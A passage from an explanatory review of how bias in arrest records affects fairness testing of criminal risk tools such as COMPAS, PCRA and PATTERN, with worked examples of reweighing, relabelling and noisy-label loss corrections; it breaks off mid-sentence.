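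This weakens the claim that very small errors undermine the calibration finding, since they do so only when they fall in an unfavorable pattern. Moderate errors still undermine the finding, even when they are random. With 7 percent hidden at random, the gap among people with medium or high scores is about seven points, and with 12 percent it is 14 points. A white defendant with one of those scores would then be considerably more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. Random errors start to undermine the finding when the share of white reoffenders police catch is about 85 percent of the share of black reoffenders they catch. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), Fogliato's follow-up on violent crime, examines whether the real difference is that large.

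Zilka and colleagues estimated the missing offences in Harris County instead of assuming the worst case. They divided the number of arrests for each type of crime by a survey estimate of how often that crime leads to arrest. The wider racial gap they found therefore does not depend on assuming the most damaging arrangement of errors. Their result is only as accurate as the surveys, though, whereas a worst-case bound needs no survey.

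### A tool that fails on the records

Recording errors can also make a fair tool look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues tested a risk score on Pennsylvania sentencing data and found that it failed the regression test on recorded rearrests. But the tool would be calibrated if 1,001 white reoffenders, or 6.9 percent of all white reoffenders, were missing from the records.

The paper describes white offenders' risk as overestimated in two sections and underestimated in a third. The tool must have overestimated it, because the regression coefficient for white offenders is negative, meaning that they had fewer new arrests than black offenders with the same score. Also, adding unrecorded reoffenders can only raise white offenders' recorded reoffending rate, so it could not correct an underestimate of their risk.

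The paper also gives two incompatible counts of white offenders, 31,607 and 65.4 percent of 55,031 people (about 36,000). The discrepancy doesn't affect the 6.9 percent figure, which is a share of reoffenders. With either count, the 1,001 hidden recidivists are about 3 percent of all white offenders.

This example is more persuasive than the COMPAS one because it doesn't need a contrived allocation. According to the paper's supplement, calibration holds if police miss white reoffenders at a constant rate. Police could miss some black reoffenders too. If they caught 80 percent of black reoffenders and about 74 percent of white ones, the two groups would have the same true rate of reoffending at each score. An agency that saw only the arrest data might think the scores were biased against white offenders and lower those offenders' scores, which would bias the tool against black offenders.

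### Significance and size

The thresholds depend partly on how many people are in the data, which is a serious weakness of pass-or-fail tests. With as many defendants as in the Broward data and a rearrest rate near 50 percent, a racial gap of about 2.6 percentage points is statistically significant. With a tenth as many defendants, the gap would have to be about 8 points, and with ten times as many, a gap of less than one point would be enough. The same tool, with the same recording errors, could therefore pass in a small county and fail in a large state.

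In Pennsylvania, the miscalibration behind the failed test averaged about three percentage points, because 1,001 extra reoffenders would raise the white reoffending rate by that much. People would disagree about whether a gap of that size is unfair, and a significance test can't settle the question. Similarly, 20 hidden recidivists would raise the overall reoffending rate of white defendants in Broward County by less than one percentage point, but the rate among those with a score of 8 would rise much more.

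A better approach is to report how large the gap is. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines miscalibration at a score z as the difference between two groups' average outcomes at that score:

δ(z) = average outcome in group 1 at score z − average outcome in group 0 at score z

It then combines these differences into a weighted sum across all scores. The sum measures how badly a tool is miscalibrated, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without making the gap itself bigger. Because the sum is a net figure, gaps in opposite directions cancel out. In the table above, when 4 percent of white defendants are hidden recidivists with medium or high scores, the white rate is six points too low in one category and eight points too high in the other. The sum could be close to zero even though both gaps are large, so an analyst also needs to check the individual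 scores.

Using effect size instead of statistical significance removes the most dramatic results, such as the 20 hidden recidivists at score 8. The AUC ranges and the wide range for the positive predictive value remain, because neither depends on a significance test.

### Later tests and extensions

Fawkes and colleagues reproduced the 2020 bounds and also showed that several kinds of bias can compound. When they allowed 5 percent of the labels in an income dataset to be wrong and 5 percent of the population to be missing, the upper bound on unfairness reached its highest possible value. They acknowledge that this, too, is a worst case. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and then adding more, to see which ones the result depends on.

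*Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) objects that the sensitivity approach has relied on a small set of benchmark datasets, which don't represent many types and levels of label error. It proposes adding known amounts of error to data instead. Researchers can then check results against the original labels, but they have to assume those labels are correct, and that assumption is disputed for arrest data.

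The most widely used of those benchmarks, ProPublica's two-year dataset, overstates rearrest. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, it mistakenly includes 998 people who were arrested again but had been scored too late to be followed for a full two years. This probably changes the AUC little, because the AUC is calculated from the false positive and false negative rates at each cut-off, which hardly change. Calibration is more vulnerable, because the mistake inflates the rearrest rate among people with the same score. Exact thresholds such as 20 or 30 people are therefore best read as a rough sign of how fragile the test is.

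Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, added label errors to the training data for seven datasets, including COMPAS. For COMPAS, they relabelled a growing share of black defendants with no recorded reoffence as reoffenders, then tested the resulting models on unaltered labels. Even at the highest error rate, they found no significant racial difference in equal opportunity, measured here as the share of people without a recorded reoffence whom the model classified correctly. Label bias did the most damage in datasets where the other inputs strongly predicted group membership. When the inputs are weak predictors of race, a model can't easily learn that the errors belong to one group.

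This is good evidence that biased labels do not always produce a biased model. It has less bearing on the 2020 argument, which is mostly about testing. Ceccon and colleagues measured fairness using labels they could treat as correct, which nobody testing a real risk tool has.

Even without hidden recidivists, it is unclear whether COMPAS is calibrated. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, followed 8,690 of the Broward defendants from release until a new arrest, a return to custody for another reason, or the end of the data. Within each risk category, they compared the number of new arrests in each racial group with the number expected if race made no difference. They then shuffled the race labels 2,000 times to see how large a gap chance could produce.

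Han and colleagues found no significant gap between black and white defendants' rearrest rates in the medium or high COMPAS risk categories. In the low category, the rate was up to 6.5 percentage points higher for black defendants, and the gap remained when they compared people with identical scores. It became statistically detectable only after about nine months of follow-up. Researchers using a shorter follow-up could have concluded that COMPAS was calibrated, and Han and colleagues suggest that this is one reason earlier studies disagreed.

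They think unequal access to housing, jobs and support after release is a plausible explanation, but also mention differences in how intensively police enforce the law. If enforcement explained the whole gap, about 154 of the 2,362 white defendants with low scores would have to have reoffended without it being recorded. That is about 4 percent of all the white defendants in the study. Their robustness checks can't rule this out, because they all take the arrest records as given. One check allowed for errors in the scores by moving a random 10 percent of black defendants from low to medium risk and 10 percent of white defendants from medium to low, and the gap remained every time.

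### A common misreading

Later papers sometimes overstate what the 2020 analysis found. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, write that it found small label biases "sufficient to lead to disparities" in how risk tools perform for different racial groups. This sounds as though the 2020 researchers measured label bias and saw it make a tool perform worse for one race.

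Fogliato and colleagues assumed values for the missing reoffending and calculated what would follow. In their abstract they claim only that small biases "may call into question the conclusions" of an analysis based on arrests. The COMPAS calculations change the outcome used to judge each defendant's score but leave the score itself the same, so they can't show that label bias caused COMPAS to score black and white defendants differently. Under Li and colleagues' definition, nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, which would put that stronger finding out of reach. The errors could also affect findings in either direction, since missing white reoffenders could be hiding a calibration gap in Broward County but could have created the appearance of one in Pennsylvania.

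## The case that rearrest is a good enough measure

Defenders of arrest-based testing accept that police miss many offences, but they don't think this makes the tests worthless. A worst-case calculation shows how unequal recording could affect a fairness finding, but it doesn't show that recording is unequal. Defenders think the evidence on whether it is unequal is fairly reassuring for serious crime. They also point out that judges and parole boards have no better data.

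### Testing on violent arrests

Police have less discretion over robbery arrests than over drug arrests, because they usually hear about a robbery from the victim. Victims can also describe the robber, which gives researchers evidence about offenders' race that doesn't depend on whom the police arrested. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, cite a finding that about 60 percent of robbery victims described their attackers as black, in line with arrest data. They add that surveys asking people about their own offending show similar racial differences, particularly for serious and violent crime. They therefore call violent arrest "the most unbiased criterion available".

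They used it to test the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers complete when a person begins supervision. The PCRA has fifteen items covering criminal history, education and work, social networks, drugs and alcohol, and attitude, and total scores range from 0 to 18. Officers use it to decide who gets the closest supervision and the most services.

Skeem and Lowenkamp matched each black person in their data with a white person of the same age and sex who had committed the same type of offence, which left 33,074 people, half of them black. They followed everyone for at least a year, and for nearly three years on average. They counted new arrests for any offence and, separately, new arrests for homicide, kidnapping, sexual assault, robbery or assault.

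| PCRA category | Any arrest, black | Any arrest, white | Violent arrest, black | Violent arrest, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

The PCRA's AUC for violent arrest was 0.72 for black people and 0.75 for white people, a difference that was not significant. Among people with the same score, the odds of a violent arrest were about 17 percent lower for white people, so the PCRA slightly overestimated white people's risk. For arrests of any kind, race did not significantly improve prediction once the score was known. Skeem and Lowenkamp conclude that the tool is essentially free of predictive bias. But the racial difference is clearer for violent arrest, the outcome they trust more, so their conclusion depends on treating a 17 percent difference in odds as unimportant.

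The average risk score was 7.4 for Black people and 6.2 for white people. Criminal history accounted for 66 percent of this gap, and education and work for another 28 percent. Critics see the criminal history share as a sign that biased past arrests are predicting biased later ones.

Skeem and Lowenkamp reject this explanation for three reasons. Criminal history predicts violent arrest about equally well for both races. The other parts of the PCRA improve the prediction even after controlling for criminal history. And earlier studies found that similar tools also predict offending reported by the people themselves or by others.

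The first two reasons don't answer the objection, because they are also based on arrests. A man without a job may commit more crimes, or he may just spend more of his day where police can see him. The third reason is much better, because it uses an outcome other than arrest. It is good evidence that the scores track behaviour, but it doesn't show that black and white people with the same score offend at the same rate.

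A modest difference in recording would change the result. In the moderate category, 16 percent of black people and 14 percent of white people were arrested for a violent offense. If police caught 57 percent of black violent reoffenders and 50 percent of white ones, the true rate of violent reoffending was 28 percent in both groups. If those rates were reversed, the true figures would be 32 percent for black people and 25 percent for white people. The second case is plausible, given the earlier evidence on arrests for robbery and assault.

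The match between victims' descriptions and arrests doesn't rule out either case, because it concerns robbery in general, whereas a calibration test requires equal recording among people with the same score. Violent arrests are also a narrow test of a tool meant to predict reoffending of any kind. Only 7 percent of the people in the PCRA study were arrested for a violent offence, compared with 27 percent for any offence, and the most common conviction in the sample was for a drug offence.

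### Calibration as the accepted test of bias

Psychologists were arguing about racial bias in school and employment tests long before ProPublica examined COMPAS. Their profession's agreed rules are in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which Flores and colleagues criticised ProPublica for ignoring. Their usual test for such bias is the regression test of calibration described earlier, including the version that lets the effect of the score differ by race.

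On this view, a difference in average scores is not evidence of bias. Skeem and Lowenkamp compare it to weighing people. Women weigh less than men on average, but that doesn't mean the scale is biased. The argument is strong for anyone who has to use a score, because if a 7 means a 50 percent risk for one defendant and a 60 percent risk for another, a judge who treats them alike is making a mistake about one of them.

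The analogy is flawed because anyone can check a scale with a known weight, but nobody has an equivalent for reoffending, so analysts have to check the score against arrests. Skeem and Lowenkamp quote a professional society's guidance for psychologists, which says that confidence in the outcome measure is "a prerequisite for an analysis of predictive bias". They prefer violent arrests for this reason. The regression test can't provide that confidence, because it takes the outcome as given.

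The COMPAS results also look less reassuring for violent arrests than for arrests in general. Flores and colleagues report these rates:

| COMPAS category | Violent arrest, black | Violent arrest, white |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13% | 9% |
| Medium | 27% | 22% |
| High | 47% | 38% |

They found no significant racial difference after holding age, sex and the exact score constant. But only 12 percent of the white defendants had a violent arrest, which makes a real difference harder to detect. The two groups' rates also differed by nine points within the "high" category, which matters if a judge sees only that word and not the exact score.

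Even a perfectly calibrated tool might not be fair to use, as Chouldechova also argues. Skeem and Lowenkamp treat whether it is fair as a moral question that they can't answer with their test.

### The comparison with human decisions

A judge deciding without a risk tool would still see the defendant's criminal history, including arrests, and Skeem and Lowenkamp point out that many sentencing guidelines already give that history a lot of weight. They argue that judges' own estimates of risk are less consistent, transparent and accurate than a good tool's. Flores and colleagues cite decades of studies in which statistical tools predicted better than unaided professionals, and say that going back to subjective judgement would be unethical.

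*An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) estimated how much better a parole board could do if it based its decisions on risk. The New York State Parole Board released about 20 percent of the people it considered between 2012 and 2015. Laqueur and Copus trained a model on 4,168 men the board had released, using 91 facts about each, such as his age, sentence and past arrests. The model predicted whether a man would be arrested for any offense, or for a violent felony, within three years. The men the board had refused had predicted risks very similar to those of the men it had released.

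But the board may have noticed signs of danger that weren't in the data. Laqueur and Copus checked this with 6,784 men whom the board had refused but who later left prison when their sentences ended. The model had predicted that 9 percent would be arrested for a violent felony, and 11.7 percent were. In 2017, when the board released 31 percent of applicants, 17.6 percent of the released men had a new arrest within a year, compared with a predicted 15 percent. If the extra men released that year explain the whole difference, their risk was about 50 percent higher than predicted.

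To be cautious, Laqueur and Copus then assumed that every refused man was twice as risky as the model predicted. Even so, they estimated that the board could have released 49 percent of applicants instead of 20 percent without raising the overall or violent arrest rate. With the original predictions, it could have released 80 percent. The board could also have released the same share of each racial group with almost no reduction in total releases.

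These are arrest rates among the people released, so the number of arrests could still go up if more people are released. If a third of released men are rearrested, releasing 20 of every 100 applicants leads to about 7 people being rearrested, and releasing 49 leads to about 16. Some of those extra arrests would have happened later anyway, because most refused applicants eventually leave prison.

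The whole comparison also uses arrests to measure reoffending. Doubling the refused men's risk allows for information the board had and the model lacked, but not for police catching black and white reoffenders at different rates. A modest difference in those rates probably wouldn't cancel out such a large gain in releases, since it would mostly reorder men with similar predictions. It matters more for the claim about race, because it could change which men from each group rank as lowest risk.

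It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better prediction. The board already had COMPAS scores, which it adopted after a 2011 law required it to focus on risk and rehabilitation. Among the men it released, about 1 percent of those imprisoned for second-degree murder were rearrested for a violent crime, compared with almost 12 percent for third-degree burglary. This suggests that the board held murderers to a stricter standard, perhaps to punish them further or because it feared a scandal. Laqueur and Copus can't tell whether the board was bad at judging risk or had other aims, and they say they are not recommending their model for parole decisions. Their study is strong evidence that this board was no safer or fairer than a risk tool, but it does little to show that a tool trained on arrests is fair.

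### Rearrest as a target in its own right

Whether arrest data contain label bias depends on what the tool is for. If an agency wants to predict arrests, a new arrest is the true outcome, not a proxy for an unobserved one. An agency might want this because an arrest uses police and court time and can make a person lose a job or a home, even if he or she did nothing wrong. A county planning how many jail beds or public defenders it needs should forecast arrests, including the unfair ones.

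The argument is much weaker when a score affects how long someone stays in prison. In the earlier example of two equally risky men, the one in the more heavily patrolled area gets the higher score. It may make sense to give him help with finding work first because of that score, but using it to keep him in prison longer takes away time with his family because of where the police patrol.

Skeem and Lowenkamp note that the same high PCRA score could be seen as giving someone access to expensive services or as exposing them to more surveillance. A person under closer supervision has more chances to be caught breaking a condition, and a judge can send them back to prison for it. Probation officers know the scores, so a score can influence the record later used to test it. When Skeem and Lowenkamp added these returns to prison to their outcome, they again found no significant racial difference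 at a given score.

Officials don't usually describe their tools as arrest forecasts. The National Institute of Justice says PATTERN, the federal prison tool, assesses people's risk of "engaging in crime" after release. An agency that states this purpose can't easily claim that it meant to predict arrests all along.

### What PATTERN's revalidations found

Federal law requires a yearly review of PATTERN's accuracy and racial neutrality. The latest revalidation on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page is from August 2024. The time credits that depend partly on PATTERN scores are still in use. The Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to oversee them in September 2026.

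For the 2024 report, the National Institute of Justice had consultants test PATTERN on 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. PATTERN has separate general and violent scores for men and women. The general scores predict the broad outcome described earlier, and the violent scores predict an arrest for homicide, sexual assault, robbery, assault, a weapons offence or another violent crime. The AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, so PATTERN ranks people by risk fairly well.

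The consultants then compared each group with white people who had the same score. In the table, −6.6 means black men had the outcome 6.6 percentage points less often than white men with the same score, so PATTERN overestimated their risk relative to white men's.

| Group | General, men | Violent, men | General, women | Violent, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | +4.9 | −7.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | +1.3 | −4.4 | +0.9* |
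| Asian | −9.3 | −2.1* | −9.9* | −3.3* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +2.2* |

*Not statistically significant.

So PATTERN's general scores fail the test the defenders prefer, even on the kind of data they prefer. The National Institute of Justice calls this its leading concern about the tool, and reports that the overestimate for black men and women has grown since the previous group of releases. PATTERN also has the unequal error rates that ProPublica objected to in COMPAS. Among men with no new arrest or return to custody, 41 percent of black men and 19 percent of white men had a medium or high general score.

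Because of label bias, the overestimate of black men's risk could be larger than these figures show. Suppose that at some score, 50 percent of white men and 43 percent of black men have a new arrest. If police catch 75 percent of white reoffenders and 80 percent of black ones, the true reoffending rates are about 67 and 54 percent. The overestimate would then be 13 points instead of seven. If police catch white reoffenders more often, it could shrink or even reverse.

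The violent scores err in the other direction, underestimating black men's risk of violent arrest. Defenders consider violent arrests more reliable, but PATTERN counts weapons offences as violent, and police can find an illegal gun by searching someone without a report from a victim. Differences in policing can therefore affect this outcome more than the one Skeem and Lowenkamp used.

In April 2022 the attorney general changed the cut-offs between risk levels to try to reduce the racial effects. Connecticut Public's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding who's released* (2022) reported that the department's planned changes would make many more black and Hispanic men eligible for classes and programmes that could lead to earlier release. Although new cut-offs can change who benefits, they can't make a score mean the same thing for each group.

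The Bureau of Prisons is working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure of reconviction. The National Institute of Justice thought this might reduce some of the racial differences in prediction, but did not know when the data would be ready. Reconviction data would leave out many arrests of people who had done nothing, but also real offences for which prosecutors dropped the charges.

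The next group due for review left prison between October 2019 and September 2020. The National Institute of Justice warns that the pandemic and the unrest of summer 2020 may have changed policing and arrests during the group's follow-up. If its rearrest rate is lower, PATTERN's reviewers will have to work out whether people committed fewer crimes or police made fewer arrests.

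## The case for reweighting or relabelling the data

A developer who thinks arrest records are biased can try to correct for the bias instead of using the records as they are or giving up on prediction. Machine learning researchers have proposed many methods for doing this. Some change how much each person counts in training, some change the recorded outcomes of selected people, and some change the formula that penalises the model's errors.

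The best argument for correcting the data is that training on raw arrest records amounts to assuming that police catch equal shares of black and white reoffenders. If a developer has good reason to think they don't, even a rough correction could bring the scores closer to people's actual behaviour. But every correction also needs an assumption, and the existing methods differ mostly in which one they make. Ceccon and colleagues describe these assumptions as simplifying.

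To compare reweighting and relabelling, suppose a dataset covers 500 black and 500 white defendants, and 255 of the black defendants (51 percent) and 195 of the white defendants (39 percent) are arrested again within two years. These are the Broward County rates.

### Weighting people until the arrest rates match

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed a method that they call reweighing. It compares the number of people in each combination of race and outcome with the number there would be if race and outcome were unrelated:

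weight = (size of the group × number of people in the file with the outcome) / (size of the file × number of people in the group with the outcome)

In the example, 450 of the 1,000 defendants have a new arrest, so each group of 500 would have 225 if race made no difference.

| Defendants | New arrest | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Yes | 255 | 225 | 0.88 |
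| Black | No | 245 | 275 | 1.12 |
| White | Yes | 195 | 225 | 1.15 |
| White | No | 305 | 275 | 0.90 |

The developer then trains an ordinary model, counting each person according to his or her weight. In the weighted file, both groups have an arrest rate of 45 percent. The developer needs to know each person's race to calculate the weights, but the finished model doesn't use race to make predictions. Some learning methods can't handle weights, so Kamiran and Calders also suggest copying some cases and deleting others until the file has the same proportions as the weighted one.

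One of the situations they had in mind closely resembles policing. Several interviewers survey hospital patients, and one of them diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, so patients in that interviewer's region look more anxious. Equalising the diagnosis rates across regions makes sense if only the interviewers differ. By the same logic, reweighing arrest data makes sense if black and white defendants reoffend at about the same rate but police catch them at different rates.

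Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, point out that reweighing implicitly enforces demographic parity, even when a developer uses it to reduce differences in error rates. If one group really has more cases of an illness and doctors record them accurately, reweighing lowers that group's predicted risk and the model misses more of its cases, as happened in the paper's simulations. But reweighing may partly correct the error if doctors have under-recorded a group's cases.

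For arrests, the first case would mean that the 12-point gap is real. Reweighing would then give more black reoffenders low scores, which would help them, whereas a low score harms an undiagnosed patient. But it would also harm their victims and give some white defendants higher scores than their behaviour warrants. The second case would mean that police miss more white reoffenders than black ones. A third possibility is that police catch white reoffenders more often, as some evidence suggests for robbery and assault. If so, the true gap is wider than 12 points and reweighing moves the scores in the wrong direction.

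Equal arrest rates in the weighted data also don't guarantee equal predictions. If black defendants have longer records on average, and a longer record still predicts arrest after weighting, even a model that doesn't use race as an input will give them higher average scores.

### Changing the recorded outcomes

Kamiran and Calders's other main method, which they call massaging, changes the labels themselves. The number of changes needed in each group is the gap in arrest rates multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by the size of the file:

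0.12 × 500 × 500 / 1,000 = 30

The developer trains a model on the original records and uses it to rank everyone by risk. The developer then relabels the 30 lowest-scoring of the black defendants with a new arrest as having none, and the 30 highest-scoring of the white defendants without a new arrest as having one. Each group now has 225 arrests, and the total is still 450. The developer trains the final model on the altered records.

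Kamiran and Calders prove that this method changes the fewest labels needed to close the gap while keeping the total number of arrests the same. Accuracy falls, at least as measured by the original records. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would have to get 60 of the 1,000 defendants "wrong" to equalise the groups, a loss of six percentage points. If the 60 changes happened to correct real recording errors, they would instead make the model better at predicting actual reoffending.

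The changes to black defendants' labels contradict the model that Fogliato and colleagues used, in which every arrest reflects a real offence. Under that model, only relabelling white defendants can equalise the groups' rates, and it would take 60 changes to raise the white rate to 51 percent. Massaging instead attributes half of the gap to false arrests of black defendants. Police do make false arrests, but the method provides no evidence that they made 30 of them, or that the 30 defendants it relabels were the ones falsely arrested.

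Massaging may also relabel the wrong white defendants. It assumes that, among those without a new arrest, the hidden recidivists are the people with the highest scores, which is one of the extreme cases in Fogliato and colleagues' bounds. They thought it more likely that hidden recidivists score lower than the reoffenders police catch. The scores also come from a model trained on the suspect records. If that model exaggerates the importance of past arrests, relabelling will reinforce this, because the white defendants it picks will tend to have long arrest records and the black defendants short ones.

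Kamiran and Calders chose the ranking to keep the loss of accuracy small, not to guess whose label is wrong. They argue that assumptions about which people are mislabelled would bias the evaluation in favour of methods that share those assumptions. That position is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but much less reasonable for an agency that wants to know who reoffended.

### Working back to the true labels

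Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, derive the weights from a theory of how the labels became biased. They assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness condition chosen by the developer, such as demographic parity, and that the recorded labels violate this condition by some amount but are otherwise as close to the true labels as possible. Such labels might come from an examiner who tries to grade accurately but has an unconscious bias against one group.

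Write t(y|x) for the true chance that a person with characteristics x has outcome y, and b(y|x) for the chance that the records show that outcome. Jiang and Nachum measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. They express the fairness condition as a function c(x, y) whose average must be zero. The recorded labels are then the b that solves this problem:

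minimise the average of Σ b(y|x) × log[b(y|x)/t(y|x)], subject to the average of Σ b(y|x) × c(x, y) being ε

Here Σ adds up the two possible outcomes and ε is the amount of bias. The usual way to solve such a problem is to add the constraint to the quantity being minimised, multiplied by an unknown number λ (lambda), and set the derivative to zero. That gives:

log[b(y|x)/t(y|x)] + λ × c(x, y) = a constant for each x

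So b(y|x) is proportional to t(y|x) × exp(−λ × c(x, y)). Reversing this gives the true labels in terms of the recorded ones:

t(y|x) is proportional to b(y|x) × exp(λ × c(x, y))

For demographic parity, c is zero for people without the outcome. For people with it, c is 1 divided by the protected group's share of the file, minus 1, if they belong to that group, and −1 if they don't. Black defendants are half of the file in the example, so c is 1 for a black defendant with a new arrest and −1 for a white one. Correcting the labels therefore multiplies every black defendant's odds of the outcome by one number and every white defendant's odds by its inverse. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

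A developer can't apply this formula directly, because the file contains only outcomes, not each person's chance of arrest. Jiang and Nachum's Theorem 1 avoids this problem by giving each case the weight exp(λ × c(x, y)), divided by the sum of that expression over both outcomes. By the theorem, training on the recorded labels with these weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, because multiplying b(y|x) by the weight gives t(y|x) times a factor that depends on the person's characteristics but not on the outcome.

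That leftover factor means the weighted file has a slightly different mix of people. In the example, a black defendant with an 80 percent recorded chance of arrest would count for 0.46 on average, and one with a 20 percent chance for 0.54. Jiang and Nachum prove that this doesn't matter if the model is flexible enough and there is enough data, but the amount of data needed can be very large. With ten inputs, their general bound on the remaining error halves only when the data grows about 17-million-fold, although the bound shrinks faster if the inputs are closely related.

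The theorem holds for the right value of λ, which the developer has to find by trial and error. Jiang and Nachum's training loop does this with a separate λ for each group. Take the simplest possible model, one that predicts each group's average:

1. Train the model with equal weights. It predicts 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, and the overall average is 45 percent.
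2. Measure how far each group is from the average. Black defendants are 6 points above it and white defendants 6 points below.
3. Subtract each difference, multiplied by a step size, from that group's λ. Both start at zero, so with a step size of 1 they become −0.06 and 0.06.
4. Calculate new weights. A black defendant now counts for 0.485 with a new arrest and 0.515 without one, and these are reversed for white defendants.
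5. Train the model again. It predicts 49.5 percent for black defendants and 40.4 percent for white defendants, so the gap has fallen from 12 points to about 9.

Repeating steps 2 to 5 brings both predictions to about 45 percent, when the two values of λ are about −0.24 and 0.24. At those values, the correction multiplies black defendants' odds by 0.78 and white defendants' odds by 1.28. Reweighing gives almost exactly the same result in this simple case. The loop has an advantage over reweighing in models with more inputs, because it checks the model's predictions and keeps adjusting the weights if a gap remains.

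For equal opportunity, the function c depends on the true labels, which nobody has. Jiang and Nachum replace c with a constant for each combination of group and recorded outcome and adjust the weights in the same way. The theorem therefore applies only approximately to fairness conditions based on error rates.

It is less clear whether arrest data fit the theory. A constant change in the odds implies that police catch about 78 percent of the lowest-risk white reoffenders and nearly all of the highest-risk ones, which is believable because frequent offenders have more chances to be caught. But for black defendants the correction lowers the reoffending rate from 51 to 45 percent, which again requires at least 30 of the 255 with new arrests to have committed no crime. Arrest records also depend on who calls the police and where officers patrol, not on an examiner who is trying to be accurate,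 so there is no particular reason for them to be as close to the truth as the amount of bias allows.

The developer's choice of fairness condition matters even more. The loop stops when the two groups' predictions match, and it would stop in the same place even if the true rates were 51 and 39 percent. Jiang and Nachum tested their method on a set of handwritten digits after changing a random 20 percent of the labels to "2", and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. But the condition they chose encouraged the model to predict a "2" 10 percent of the time, which was the true share. To set a condition this way for a risk tool, a developer would need to know the true reoffending rate in advance.

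### Correcting for a known recording rate

A developer who knows what share of reoffenders police catch can use a more direct method. Most models learn by minimising a loss, a number that grows as predictions get further from the labels. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed how to change the loss so that, on average, training on wrong labels gives the same result as training on correct ones.

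Their general formula allows for errors in both directions. It becomes simpler if every arrest reflects a real offence. Let r be the recording rate, L1 the loss if the person reoffended and L0 the loss if he or she didn't. Then:

corrected loss for a person with a new arrest = [L1 − (1 − r) × L0] / r

corrected loss for a person without one = L0

This works because the wrong penalties cancel out on average. If a person reoffended, police catch him with probability r, and the top formula applies. With probability 1 − r, they don't, and the model is wrongly penalised by L0. The average is L1 − (1 − r) × L0 + (1 − r) × L0, which equals L1, the correct loss.

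Suppose police catch every black reoffender and 76.5 percent of white ones. Each white defendant with a new arrest then counts as 1.31 reoffenders and minus 0.31 non-reoffenders. The 195 white defendants with a new arrest therefore count as 255 reoffenders, and 60 people are subtracted from the 305 without one, leaving 245 non-reoffenders. These totals match those for black defendants. Unlike massaging, the method doesn't require deciding which 60 people reoffended without being caught. It also doesn't require assuming that black and white defendants reoffend at the same rate. If police caught 80 percent of black reoffenders and 75 percent of white ones, the same formula would give true reoffending rates of 64 percent for black defendants and 52 percent for white defendants.

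The correction is even simpler for a tool that only sorts people into high and low risk. A developer who wants to flag anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of reoffending can train an ordinary model on arrests and lower the cut-off for white defendants to 50 percent of r, or about 38 percent. Natarajan and colleagues prove that giving different weights to the two kinds of mistake has the same effect. Here, errors on white defendants with a new arrest would count about 1.6 times as much as errors on those without one.

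The main weakness of this correction is that it requires the recording rate, r, which can't be estimated from arrest data. If r were 90 percent, white defendants' true reoffending rate would be 43 percent, but if r were 60 percent, it would be 65 percent. The corrected loss also becomes unstable when r is low, because a few arrests have to represent many hidden offences. At a recording rate of 30 percent, each arrest would count as 3.3 reoffenders and minus 2.3 non-reoffenders.

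Natarajan and colleagues say that users don't need to know the error rates in practice because they can choose them by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. This is poor advice if the held-out data are also arrest records, because it selects the value that best predicts arrest, not reoffending. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need for error rates a bottleneck and proposes a loss function that doesn't require them. A related field, positive-unlabelled learning, treats people without a recorded outcome as unknown instead of negative. Its methods use the true base rate in place of the error rate, as *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) explains. For arrests, the two rates give the same information, since the recording rate is the arrest rate divided by the reoffending rate.

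### What a fairness constraint can recover

A fairness constraint can make a model more accurate when the training labels are biased, although people usually expect it to reduce accuracy. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that under certain conditions, the model that makes the fewest errors on biased data while satisfying equal opportunity is the most accurate model on the true data, and the developer can find it without estimating the bias.

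Their main example is hiring, where biased managers have marked some good candidates from a disadvantaged group as bad. The missing label is desirable in hiring but undesirable in arrest data, so the groups' roles are reversed. White defendants are the group with missing labels, the uncorrected model is too lenient towards them, and the correction raises their scores without lowering anyone's.

In Blum and Stangl's model, the best possible classifier for each group flags the same share of people, and its flags are wrong for the same share of people, η (eta). The two groups therefore have equal true base rates. Police then miss each white reoffender with the same probability, ν (nu), regardless of his or her characteristics. With η at one third and ν at 23.5 percent, the example looks like this:

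| Defendants | Flagged, new arrest | Flagged, no new arrest | Not flagged, new arrest | Not flagged, no new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 177 | 88 | 78 | 157 |
| White | 135 | 130 | 60 | 175 |

The best classifier flags 69 percent of the people with a new arrest in each group (177 of 255 and 135 of 195). It satisfies equal opportunity on the records because the white reoffenders whom police caught are a random sample of all white reoffenders. It fails equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, so a developer who insisted on equalized odds would have to reject it. Among people with no new arrest, it flags 36 percent of black defendants and 43 percent of white ones, because the white group includes 60 people who reoffended but were not arrested.

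Satisfying the constraint isn't enough, because another model might also satisfy it and make fewer errors on the biased records. Blum and Stangl show that this can't happen if:

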